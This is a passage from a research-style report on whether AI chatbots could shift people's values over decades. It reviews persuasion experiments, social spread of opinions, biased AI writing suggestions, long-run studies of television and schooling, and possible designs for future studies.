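| Lyu and colleagues | Two weeks, on the same dilemmas | Policies, but in the same session | Not tested (voting intentions only) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Gone by the next dilemma | New questions, no remaining effect | Not tested |

Lyu and colleagues come closest, but a stronger version of their study would ask about the policies two weeks later, in a separate survey. Outside this group of studies, Hackenburg and colleagues did measure a costly act, donation, though the experiment's effect didn't last.

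An influence that fails these tests could still be harmful, since a person can vote on an opinion that lasts only until election day. But predicting that AI will change a population's values requires evidence of an influence that passes these tests, and so far there is no such evidence.

### Children who grow up with chatbots

Many people now start using chatbots before they are old enough to take part in these experiments. A Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025 found that about two-thirds of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 used AI chatbots, and about three in ten used them every day. How often teenagers use chatbots does not measure influence, since a teenager can ask for help with chemistry every evening without discussing values. But if people form most of their values before 18, chatbots' ordinary answers about friendship, fairness or religion would matter most in this age group.

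Researchers have good ethical reasons to leave children out of persuasion experiments. Research rules generally require both a parent's permission and the child's agreement, and they allow less risk than for adults. Researchers usually explain the purpose of a persuasion experiment afterwards, which lets adults reconsider, but a ten-year-old may not fully understand the explanation. The researchers couldn't be sure of undoing a change in how she thinks about honesty or loyalty. Parents would also have reason to object to a stranger experimenting on their child's values, even if the experiment worked as planned. Companies face no equivalent review when they release chatbots that children go on to use, so many children are exposed to an influence that researchers would struggle to get permission to test.

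Experiments on children also face practical obstacles. The online platforms that supply most participants accept only adults, so researchers would have to recruit through schools or families, which is slow and expensive. Children also find it harder to use a 100-point scale consistently. And an experiment that measures movement from an initial opinion doesn't suit someone who has no opinion yet. When a chatbot gives a child her first account of what fairness means, it helps determine what the scale means to her more than it moves her along it.

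Waiting until these children are old enough won't solve the problem. A child who was eight when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 will turn 18 in 2032 and can join an ordinary persuasion experiment. But by then the treatment and control groups will both have grown up with chatbots, so the experiment will measure only the effect of one more conversation.

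## Whether influence spreads from person to person

Someone who has changed her mind may argue with her sister about it, post about it online or bring up her children differently. If people often pass on a changed view in this way (social propagation), a chatbot that persuades one person in ten could also change the minds of many of the other nine. If friends usually talk people out of their new views, the chatbot will matter less than the experiments suggest. A standard persuasion experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it works only if participants don't influence one another.

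### What individual random assignment assumes

In the potential outcomes framework, each participant has two possible ratings, one for each conversation she could have. This assumes that her rating depends only on her own conversation. When another participant's conversation also affects it, statisticians call this interference. If she shares a flat with another participant whose conversation can affect her rating, she has four possible ratings, one for each combination of their two conversations. In a group of 20 people who all influence one another, each person has 2²⁰ possible ratings, or more than a million.

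Interference can make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a persuasive conversation with an AI moves people by 10 points, and each treated person then moves a friend in the control group by 4. The researchers would measure a difference of 6 points, because they would subtract the friend's 4 points even though the AI indirectly caused them.

Online experiments mostly avoid influence spreading between participants because the participants are strangers. The 4,055 people in the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues are fewer than one in 10,000 British adults, so hardly any of them would have known another participant. That protects the comparison between the groups, but it also leaves social interaction out of the experiment.

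Effects may also fade faster when participants are scattered among people who haven't used the chatbot than they would if everybody used it. After the chat, a participant returns to friends who may pull her back towards her old view. If they had all had the same conversation, their views would have moved too, and they would pull her back less. On the exponential curve used earlier, 1.9 points remain after ten months. If friends caused half of each month's loss, and treating everyone removed that half, about 5.2 points would remain. The AI follow-ups did not measure how much of the fading comes from friends.

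### The social multiplier

A simple formula shows how much spread could matter. Say that a conversation with an AI moves a person by 2 points directly, and that she also moves by a share γ (gamma) of the average shift among the people around her:

her shift = 2 + γ × average shift around her

If everyone has the conversation, everyone shifts by the same amount *x*, so:

*x* = 2 + γ*x*

*x* = 2 / (1 − γ)

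With γ = 0.5, the direct effect of 2 points leads to another 1 point as people respond to each other, then another 0.5, and so on, with the total approaching 4. Economists call the factor 1/(1 − γ) the social multiplier. If people react against a trend, γ is negative and the total is smaller than the direct effect.

| γ | Shift when everyone talks with the AI | Shift in a trial with a few scattered participants |
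|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 |

The trial's result is the same in every row because almost nobody around a participant has talked with the AI, so the average shift among the people around her is close to zero.

A larger trial would not necessarily help. Suppose γ is 0.8 and researchers randomly assign half of a town to the conversation, which directly moves each participant by 2 points. The town's average shift is then 5 points, and each person picks up 0.8 of that, or 4 points, from the rest of the town. Treated people move by 6 points and controls by 4, so the difference is still 2. The researchers would miss most of the effect because it reached both groups.

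The formula can change what seemingly settled results mean. Kalla's covert chatbot shifted answers to a policy question by 1 percentage point. If everyone had used it, the eventual shift would be about 0.7 points at γ = −0.5 and 5 points at γ = 0.8. The eventual shift is very sensitive to γ when γ is high, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. γ probably differs between topics, because people may follow their friends on clothes but not on religion.

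### Votes that spread between friends

The largest experiments on whether influence spreads from person to person concern voting. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) randomly assigned the adult Americans who visited Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections to one of three groups. About 60 million saw a message that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and photos of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the photos, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records.

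Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' photos than among those who saw nothing. The message without photos had no measurable effect.

Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who had seen the message with photos to the friends of people in the control group. People were assigned to these groups at random, so their friends should otherwise have been alike. Each close friend who received the message made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Close friends were those in the top fifth for interaction on the site, about 10 per user. The other 139 or so friends had no detectable effect on voting. The researchers estimate that the message added about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends.

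The size of the spread is less certain than it appears from these totals. The measured effect per close friend was 0.224 points, only a little outside the range of −0.181 to 0.174 that chance alone would usually produce.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) replicated the finding during the 2012 presidential election, which makes it more credible. The study matched 15 million users to voting records and found that the banner message directly raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned the message added 0.10 points. Under a stricter definition of close friends, people had about five each, so about two additional friends voted for every person the message mobilized directly (5 × 0.10 / 0.24). News-feed stories about friends who had voted did not produce this spread, which fits the researchers'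 view that such influence works mainly through relationships that also exist offline.

Total votes were therefore 5.7 times the direct votes in 2010 and 3 times in 2012. In the formula above, these ratios correspond to a γ of about 0.8 for 2010 and 0.7 for 2012.

Those figures can't be used to estimate how values spread. Voting is a single act that most people already approve of, so a friend may only need to remind them. The message didn't argue for a party, and public records don't show whom people voted for. A chatbot conversation is also private, so it is more like the message without photos, which had no effect.

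### Norms in schools

In *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow studied behavior that lasts longer than a day. They mapped friendships among 24,191 students in 56 schools, then chose some of the schools at random. In each of these, a randomly selected group of 20 to 32 students, about 5% to 7% of an average school, took part in a program that encouraged them to oppose conflict publicly.

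The original paper reported that disciplinary reports of conflict fell by 30% compared with the other schools. Paluck and colleagues' *Correction* (2018) lowered the figure to 25%, mainly because the original calculation divided an effect adjusted for background differences by an unadjusted average. It also noted that the overall effect is not statistically significant. Other results fit the idea of spread better. The effect was stronger when the group included more "social referents", students who attract a lot of attention. According to the US National Science Foundation, students in the program's schools also reported talking more with their friends about how to avoid conflict.

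*Changing climates of conflict* is useful here because it covers adolescents, whom persuasion experiments leave out. It found that a perception of conflict as less normal spread among students, but such a perception can change behavior without changing values. For example, a student may stop fighting because she expects disapproval, even if she cares no more about peace than before.

Conversely, chatbots could change what many people privately think about a norm while everyone goes on obeying it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* explains that people may share reasons to change and still not act on them, because those who go first are often worse off for it. Until some people spoke up, others would see no change to respond to, and γ would stay close to zero.

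### Simple and complex contagion

Sociologists call it simple contagion when a single contact can be enough to pass something on, such as a cold or a rumor. In complex contagion, a person changes only after several people around her have changed, often because changing alone would be risky or pointless.

The difference matters a great deal for a technology with many users. Suppose everyone has 10 friends and a chatbot persuades a random 5% of people. If each persuaded friend has a 10% chance of passing the view on, about 5% of people will get it from a friend. If people need at least three persuaded friends before they change, only about 1% will have that many. If the chatbot persuades 20% of people instead, the share who get the view from a friend under simple contagion rises roughly in proportion, to 18%, but the share with at least three persuaded friends jumps to 32%.

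*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a jump of this kind among 194 people in 10 online groups. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who always used a different one.

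In the five groups where accomplices made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% accomplices, between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra accomplice made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no attachment to any name and lost money whenever they failed to match, whereas people outside the experiment may be emotionally committed to their customs. Values are even less like this game, because a woman who puts freedom first doesn't automatically lose anything when her neighbor puts security first, though she may make fewer friends.

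The accomplices also never wavered, unlike people whom an AI has persuaded. In the ten-month follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained. If this means that one persuaded person in seven kept the new view permanently, a chatbot that persuaded an entire population would leave a committed minority of 14%, well below the threshold in the game.

Theory suggests that a sudden shift requires a receptive majority or near-majority. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* models a population where some people always act, some never act, and the rest join once enough others have. The final share of people who act can jump when those who always act make up roughly 15% to 22% of the population, provided that at least about half of the population is willing to act at all. Otherwise the change is gradual.

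People's responses to those around them can also vary over time. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, 148 people in small groups repeatedly chose between two options after seeing how many others had picked each. Models of such groups described individual choices unrealistically if they left out people's tendency to stick with their last choice and to follow a rising trend. So γ could be low while a value is stable and much higher once the value starts to change. A measurement taken during the stable period would then be a poor guide to γ during the change.

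### One model with many users

A popular chatbot gives similar answers to millions of people, so its mistakes reach far more people than a friend's do. If 1,000 people each ask a different adviser the same question, and each adviser is typically wrong by 10 points in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the average answer is off by about 0.3 points (10/√1,000). If they all ask the same model and it is wrong by 10 points, the average is off by the full 10.

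Even on questions of value, which may have no correct answer, the slants of many separate advisers partly cancel out, while a single model's slant does not. Friends who use the same model are also less able to correct one another, and when one of them repeats its answer, that can seem like independent confirmation.

There is some evidence that people pick up language from AI models and use it in ordinary life. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites studies that found language patterns typical of AI in human speech and writing. These patterns don't show whether people learned them from a chatbot or from each other, and a person can adopt words a model often uses without adopting its values.

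#### Biased writing suggestions

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether AI can shift people's opinions by suggesting sentences as they write (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor the tests. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered questions about several topics, so that the purpose of the study was less obvious.

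People who saw the suggestions ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The suggestions also had a larger effect than the list. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text moved toward the AI's position, but they weren't randomly assigned to ignore it, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways.

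For the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They gave GPT-4 a liberal slant on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and a conservative one on fracking and voting rights for felons. Participants' opinions again moved towards the AI's slant, while the control group's did not move. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it straight afterwards made a difference.

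Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), which covers earlier experiments by the same team, the information scientist Mor Naaman says co-writing feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid." This feeling could help a slanted view spread, because someone who believes a view is her own will pass it on as her own, and the text she sends to colleagues or friends may also carry the slant. But the experiments measured only the writers' attitudes.

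Naaman also extends the findings to whole populations, remarking in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change an election result. The experiments offer only limited support for this, because they measured neither votes nor lasting effects. The researchers also chose the bias themselves. Naaman considers deliberate bias in commercial products "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, but how far one direction of bias would dominate depends on what else people read and hear.

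### Rival models, personal slants and friends who argue back

Competition between AI companies could prevent any one slant from taking over. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* models a population in which two groups hold opposite opinions and never change them. If one group is small enough, the other can suddenly win over everyone else once it grows large enough. If the smaller group exceeds a critical size, the other group gains support only gradually as it grows. Loyal users of competing chatbots might prevent sudden shifts in the same way, if the chatbots really gave conflicting answers.

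They may not disagree much. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a London think tank reported in 2024 that 23 of 24 AI platforms had a left-leaning bias in almost all categories of policy questions. If *n* equally popular models are each typically off by σ points, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

typical error of the average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

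Averaging four models that are each off by 10 points would reduce the error to 5 points if their errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by 7.9 points, and adding more models could never bring that below 7.1.

Chatbots could instead lean towards each user's own views. *Beyond One-Way Influence* notes that it is unclear whether personalization makes models influence people more, people influence models more, or both. If answers mainly reinforce users' existing views, how far opposing sides move apart depends partly on whom people talk to. Suppose a personalized chatbot pushes half of a population 2 points one way and the other half 2 points the other way. If everyone mixes freely, the average shift around each person is zero, and the gap between the halves grows by 4 points. If people talk only to their own side and γ is 0.5, each half moves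 4 points and the gap grows by 8.

Friends may repeat what an AI has argued, but they may also resist it. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) tested how a companion's reaction affects persuasion by having people talk with two AI agents at once. One agent tried to persuade the participant, while the other played a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the listener appeared persuaded, while resistance from the listener suppressed the change. A skeptical friend's reaction probably matters more than an unfamiliar AI's, although the experiment didn't include friends.

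Hackenburg and colleagues mention another possible limit: people might learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as coming from an AI. They call the evidence for this weak, because labeling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their persuasive effect. They also ask how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion. A teenager who asks a chatbot about a moral question might otherwise have asked her friends. If she stops asking them, they lose a chance to correct the AI's view or to spread it, so AI could change γ itself.

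### Whether people persuaded by AI persuade others

A brief search of preprints and the web found no study that measured whether people persuaded by an AI go on to persuade others, though one may exist. Without such a study, any value of γ for AI persuasion is a guess.

The nearest evidence comes from studies of what people do after a conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Signing a petition is a small step towards spreading a view, because a petition appeals to others. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so researchers can't assume that someone whose rating changes a lot will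 campaign for the new opinion.

Participants in the original conspiracy experiments became more willing to argue with people who believed their theory, but the researchers didn't observe any arguments or ask the other people whether they had changed their minds. The 2022 experiment in which people copied an AI's unintuitive solution did test whether the AI's influence spread to the next learners, and it did not.

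Researchers could test this directly by recruiting pairs of friends, giving only one of each pair the persuasive conversation, and later surveying the other. But the effect on the friend may be tiny. If the participant moves by 13 points and her friend by 5% of that, the friend moves by 0.65 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting that shift would take about 23,000 friends in each group, although also surveying them beforehand could greatly reduce the number. The Facebook experiments could detect such small effects because they covered millions of users. The companies that run popular chatbots are among the few organizations with a comparable number of users.

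## Which studies could observe change over decades

Waiting thirty years for evidence about chatbots is impractical, but researchers have used natural experiments to trace the influence of older media and schools over several decades. In a natural experiment, researchers compare places or cohorts whose exposure differed for reasons unrelated to their values.

### Television and schools, decades later

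In the early 1980s, the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial television network, Mediaset, largely by taking over local stations and their transmitters. By 1985, about half of the population could receive a good signal. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) compared towns that had Mediaset by then with similar towns that got it later. They used the fact that terrain can give two towns at the same distance from a transmitter very different signals, and they assumed that this terrain was unrelated to the towns' politics. In support of this assumption, they found that the signal differences due to terrain were unrelated to earlier election results.

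Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. Towns with early access to Mediaset, his television network, gave his party about 1 percentage point more of the vote, and the advantage lasted through five elections, until 2008. Among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 when Mediaset arrived, the effect was close to 10 points.

A persuasion experiment in 1985 would have missed Mediaset's later effect on support for Berlusconi. The network showed almost only light entertainment and films at the time, so there was no political message to test, and Berlusconi didn't found his party until eight years later. Durante and colleagues offer different explanations for the two age groups. People who had watched as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics, which may have made Berlusconi's simple language more appealing to them. Older viewers grew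 attached to the network and later watched its news programs, which favored him.

In 2013 the effect on Berlusconi's party disappeared, but the same towns gave more support to a new populist party, the Five Star Movement. In surveys, voters with early access were more receptive to populist messages but did not lean towards traditional right-wing values. The study therefore shows a political effect that lasted over twenty years, but not that anyone's values changed. Mediaset also reached 98% of the population by the end of 1990, so the comparison measures only the effect of a few extra years of commercial television, and the effect on a society of having it at all remains unknown.

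Brazilian television also spread gradually. The network Rede Globo began broadcasting in 1965, and governments handed out many of the later licenses as political favors. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) used the date the signal reached each of 3,475 areas. Families in Globo's soap operas were much smaller than real ones. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

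Once an area received Globo's signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 6% lower, roughly the difference associated with two more years of schooling. Fertility did not start to fall before the signal arrived, as it should have if Globo had moved into areas where families were already shrinking. A rival network that showed imported programs had no significant effect, which suggests the content of Globo's soap operas mattered.

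The response came mainly from women well past adolescence. The effect was insignificant at ages 15 to 24, but reached 8% at 25 to 34 and 11% at 35 to 44, mostly because women had their last child earlier. This is a reason not to assume that media can change only the young. But the census recorded births, not attitudes, so these women may have wanted fewer children without caring any less about family. The effect was also small compared with the national decline in fertility, from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991.

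#### Nazi schooling

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, compared birth cohorts using surveys from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale to each of three questions about Jews. Germans born in the 1930s, who were 6 to 15 years old when the war ended, were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than other Germans, among whom the share was 3.6%. So what children learned under the Nazi regime could still show in their answers half a century later.

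These children also lived through a devastating war, so differences between their cohort and others may reflect the war as well. Voigtländer and Voth partly address this by showing that the effect was strongest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914, a pattern that is hard to explain by wartime hardship alone. Deaths also distort the comparison. Men born in the 1920s did not have an unusually high share of committed antisemites, probably because many of the most fanatical had volunteered for units with very high casualties.

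The numbers of radio subscribers and cinema seats in a town did not predict the extra antisemitism among these cohorts. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of it to schools and the Hitler Youth. They inferred this by elimination, because attendance was compulsory and there were no unschooled children to compare.

They also found more antisemitism among people born after 1945, and even after 1975, in the towns where indoctrination had worked best. Parents and neighbors may have passed their views on, although something else about these towns could have influenced every generation. If the views spread this way, a study that followed only people who went to Nazi schools would have missed part of the harm.

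These studies show that an influence in childhood can have detectable effects decades later. They are a poor guide to how large any effect of AI might be because, unlike chatbots, none of these channels learned from each user.

### Generations in the laboratory

Psychologists can create a sequence of generations within hours by replacing the members of a group one at a time. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used this method to find out how long an arbitrary norm survives. MacNeil and Sherif describe that experiment and a later one of their own in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*.

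Participants sat in a dark room and estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move, and people left to themselves settled on about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted accomplices who claimed to see 15 or 16 inches. They then replaced the accomplices with newcomers, and later the earliest newcomers too. The newcomers went along with the exaggeration, but each tended to guess a little lower than the people she had learned from. The exaggeration outlasted the accomplices by several generations before it died out.

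MacNeil and Sherif suspected that a norm of 15 or 16 inches was too strange and too narrow to last, so they tried two broader ones. The table shows the average estimate, in inches, in groups with no accomplices left.

| Norm that accomplices had taught | First generation | Fourth generation | Eighth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| About 12 inches | 11.2 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| About 18 inches | 15.9 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

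The more extreme norm broke down faster, and within four generations estimates under it had fallen below those under the moderate one. The exact figures are unreliable because each row has only two groups.

These norms faded because participants could look at the light and judge for themselves. A 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif also describe, used a task with no such natural answer. Groups of three played a number game using a procedure the researchers had assigned. Groups given a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups given an easy procedure kept it for all 11 generations, although many others would have worked just as well.

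A value that people pick up from AI would probably fade if family, religion and experience kept leading each new generation back to an older view. But it might last long after the AI that introduced it was gone if people had no particular reason to prefer an alternative.

#### Chains that include machines

The 2025 experiment by Brinkmann divided 1,155 participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Players earned points by choosing a path through a network, and the best strategy was to accept losses early. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned this strategy through practice. In 9 of these 15 populations, people in every later generation used the strategy, although only the first generation included programs. Only one of the 600 people in the 15 populations without programs discovered it.

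Players saw how well members of the previous generation had scored before choosing whom to copy, and 90% of the first learners chose a machine. Brinkmann also ran a computer simulation in which learners copied someone at random, and the machines in it brought no lasting benefit. The simulation may be closer to how people acquire values, because values don't have scores.

More recent chains use language models. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes one in which each model rewrites the previous model's text under the same instruction, and people judge the final text. In some of the chains in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a person does one of four jobs (planning, writing, reviewing or revising a story) and AI agents do the other three. Researchers could adapt this design to moral advice to find out which step must involve a person for human priorities to survive.

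Laboratory generations allow random assignment and, unlike ordinary persuasion experiments, show whether something passes from one person to the next. But in these studies a new participant stands in for a new generation. Brinkmann's participants were adults who already had values of their own and typically finished in under 14 minutes, whereas a child spends years learning from people she loves and depends on.

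### Giving AI to whole schools and towns

To study AI itself, researchers could use the same kind of delay that made the television studies possible. If a company or government introduces an AI tutor in some regions before others, they can calculate:

effect = change in early regions − change in late regions

Suppose support for a norm rises from 40% to 46% where the tutor arrives first and from 40% to 44% elsewhere. The estimated effect is then 2 percentage points. This assumes that support would have risen by the same amount in both places without the tutor, which is doubtful if the early regions are richer or more urban.

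AI raises a further problem that the television studies did not face. Regions that get access later may receive a newer model, which developers have already trained on feedback from the early regions. Comparing the regions then mixes the effect of earlier access with the effect of a different product.

Assigning access to whole schools at random removes the worry about richer regions, and it lets students influence each other as they normally would. The price is a much larger study, because students in the same school resemble each other and each one adds less information. With *m* students per school and a correlation *r* between schoolmates' answers, the number of students a trial needs grows by a factor of:

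1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With 500 students per school and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 11. A trial with 40 such schools would include 20,000 students but be only about as precise as one with 1,800 unrelated people. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 3.3 points. Detecting the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months would take about 120 schools.

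#### Measuring the spread

A comparison of schools with and without AI gives the total effect, but it can't separate the AI's influence from that of classmates. Researchers can separate the two with two-stage randomization, in which they first assign each town a share of residents who will get access and then choose those residents at random. The table applies the social multiplier from earlier, with a direct effect of 2 points and γ = 0.5.

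| Share of the town with access | Shift among people with access | Shift among people without access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

As in the earlier example, people with access are always 2 points ahead of their neighbors. The last column shows how much the change spread, because people without access could have moved only through contact with others. If γ were zero, the column would be all zeros.

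The design depends on towns not influencing one another, which is hard to guarantee when teenagers in different towns watch the same videos. Researchers can also measure spread only while they keep access unequal, which few towns would accept for thirty years.

#### Panels linked to usage logs

In a long panel study, researchers could recruit ten-year-olds, ask about their values every few years and, with their families' permission, link the answers to records of their conversations with AI. The researchers would then know what the children had discussed and whether a conversation came before or after a change in their values.

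The order of events doesn't show what caused the change. A girl may ask a chatbot about religion because she is already losing her faith. To solve this, a company could randomly give consenting users one of two versions of its assistant for several years, and the panel could follow both groups long afterwards. The study would still have gaps, because one company's logs leave out what people ask its competitors, and families who agree to share such private records are probably unusual. Dropout would add to these problems every year.

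### The vanishing control group

In September 2026, OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, roughly one in seven people in the world. Many people still don't use it, but differences between them and users would mostly reflect country, age and income. The minority of American teenagers who don't use chatbots may have stricter parents or less interest in technology than those who do, and they still encounter AI through search engines and friends.

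A randomized trial has trouble detecting the effect of AI if many people in the control group use it anyway. Suppose 95% of students use chatbots in schools that provide them, and 80% of students in the control schools use them on their own phones. If using a chatbot shifts a student's answers by 5 points, the two sets of schools will differ by only 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points. Detecting that difference takes about 40 times as many schools as it would if no control students used chatbots, and if everyone in both groups uses them, no number of schools is enough.

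Voigtländer and Voth faced the same difficulty with schools and addressed it by comparing children of the Nazi period with people born earlier and later. There may be no later cohort that grows up without AI. If people who grow up after 2022 hold different values from their parents, researchers will have trouble telling the influence of AI from a trend that was already under way. They can make this easier by measuring children's values now, while some have had little contact with chatbots.

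They can also randomly assign people to different AI assistants, which still works when everybody uses AI. This would show whether developers' choices affect people's values, which may be the more useful question once AI is everywhere. But it can't detect effects that all the assistants share. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction, so comparing those models would have found little difference.

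### Words as a control group

Language researchers have managed without unexposed people by comparing words instead. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tracked these words in podcasts for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a preprint they have since extended with newer data. They kept only spontaneous conversations, because ChatGPT might have written the scripted ones.

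For each word, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Thirteen to eighteen months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes that contained "delve" was about 44% higher than its control (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

The researchers also tested the mechanism in an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

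*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) uses a simpler before-and-after comparison of 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, and the overall rise was moderate but statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no clear trend. The paper leaves open whether AI caused the change, since words also become fashionable for other reasons. The synthetic controls and the experiment make AI a more likely cause.

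The later changes matter more for long-term forecasts. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to about 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. The decline of "delve" began around the time OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o, for free and people were starting to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing. GPT-5 uses the word much less than its predecessors did.

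Extrapolating from the first 18 months would have given the wrong direction of change. The episode looks like a small example of people and AI changing together, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether the new models or the public's embarrassment mattered more.

Researchers could look for similar breaks in regular opinion surveys when a major model comes out. But "delve" was a good marker because few other things could have made it spread so suddenly. Support for equality or tradition responds to wars, prices and elections, and it usually changes so slowly that a gradual influence from AI would leave no visible break.

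### Simulated societies

Researchers can also simulate a control group. They can have thousands of language-model agents play people with different backgrounds, run the simulation for thirty simulated years with and without AI advisers, and compare the results. This costs little and harms nobody, but it is informative only if the agents change their values as people do.

Tests against human data have been encouraging over short periods. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each person. On the General Social Survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks, an agent at that level would get 68% of her answers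 right.

This shows that a model can describe a person well at one moment. It doesn't test whether the model can predict how that person will change with age, because hardly anyone's values change in two weeks, and a simulated person who never changed would do just as well. At the rate of lasting change used in an earlier example, 1% every two years, a simulation in which nobody ever changes would be wrong for 1% of people after two years and 15% after thirty.

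A harder test would start the agents in 1973 and check whether they reproduce how American attitudes towards same-sex relationships changed, including the reversal around 1990. But language models have been trained on text about these events, so the agents could reproduce the changes from memorized text. Researchers would need models trained only on text from before the change. Even then, one success would not show that the agents respond correctly to a technology that no earlier generation grew up with.

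Simulations are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter. In Brinkmann's simulation, which used simple rules instead of language models, the machines' influence depended on whether learners could recognize the best performer. Researchers can test that condition with real people.

### What would favor each view

Suppose a company randomly gave consenting families one of two assistants with noticeably different outlooks, then switched everyone to the same one after three years. The case for lasting influence would be much stronger if the two groups of children still differed ten years later in how they spent their money and time, and on questions that neither assistant had discussed. If their parents differed too, that would support using experiments on adults to predict long-run change.

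If the groups ended up with similar values, that would support the view that experiments overstate AI's influence, but only under three conditions. First, the usage logs would have to show that the relevant values had come up often, because otherwise a small effect might only mean rare exposure, as it might in Kalla's study. Second, the estimate would have to be precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about a point. Third, people without access in towns with heavy AI use would have to show no shift either.

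Evidence for the third view would have to come from studies of models that change, such as the trial suggested earlier, which compares communities using retrained models with communities using frozen ones. If both versions had the same effect in the first month but the two groups' values were far apart several years later, the initial experiment would have missed the most important effect. If the first month's results predicted the later ones equally well in both groups, the argument from mutual change would be much weaker.
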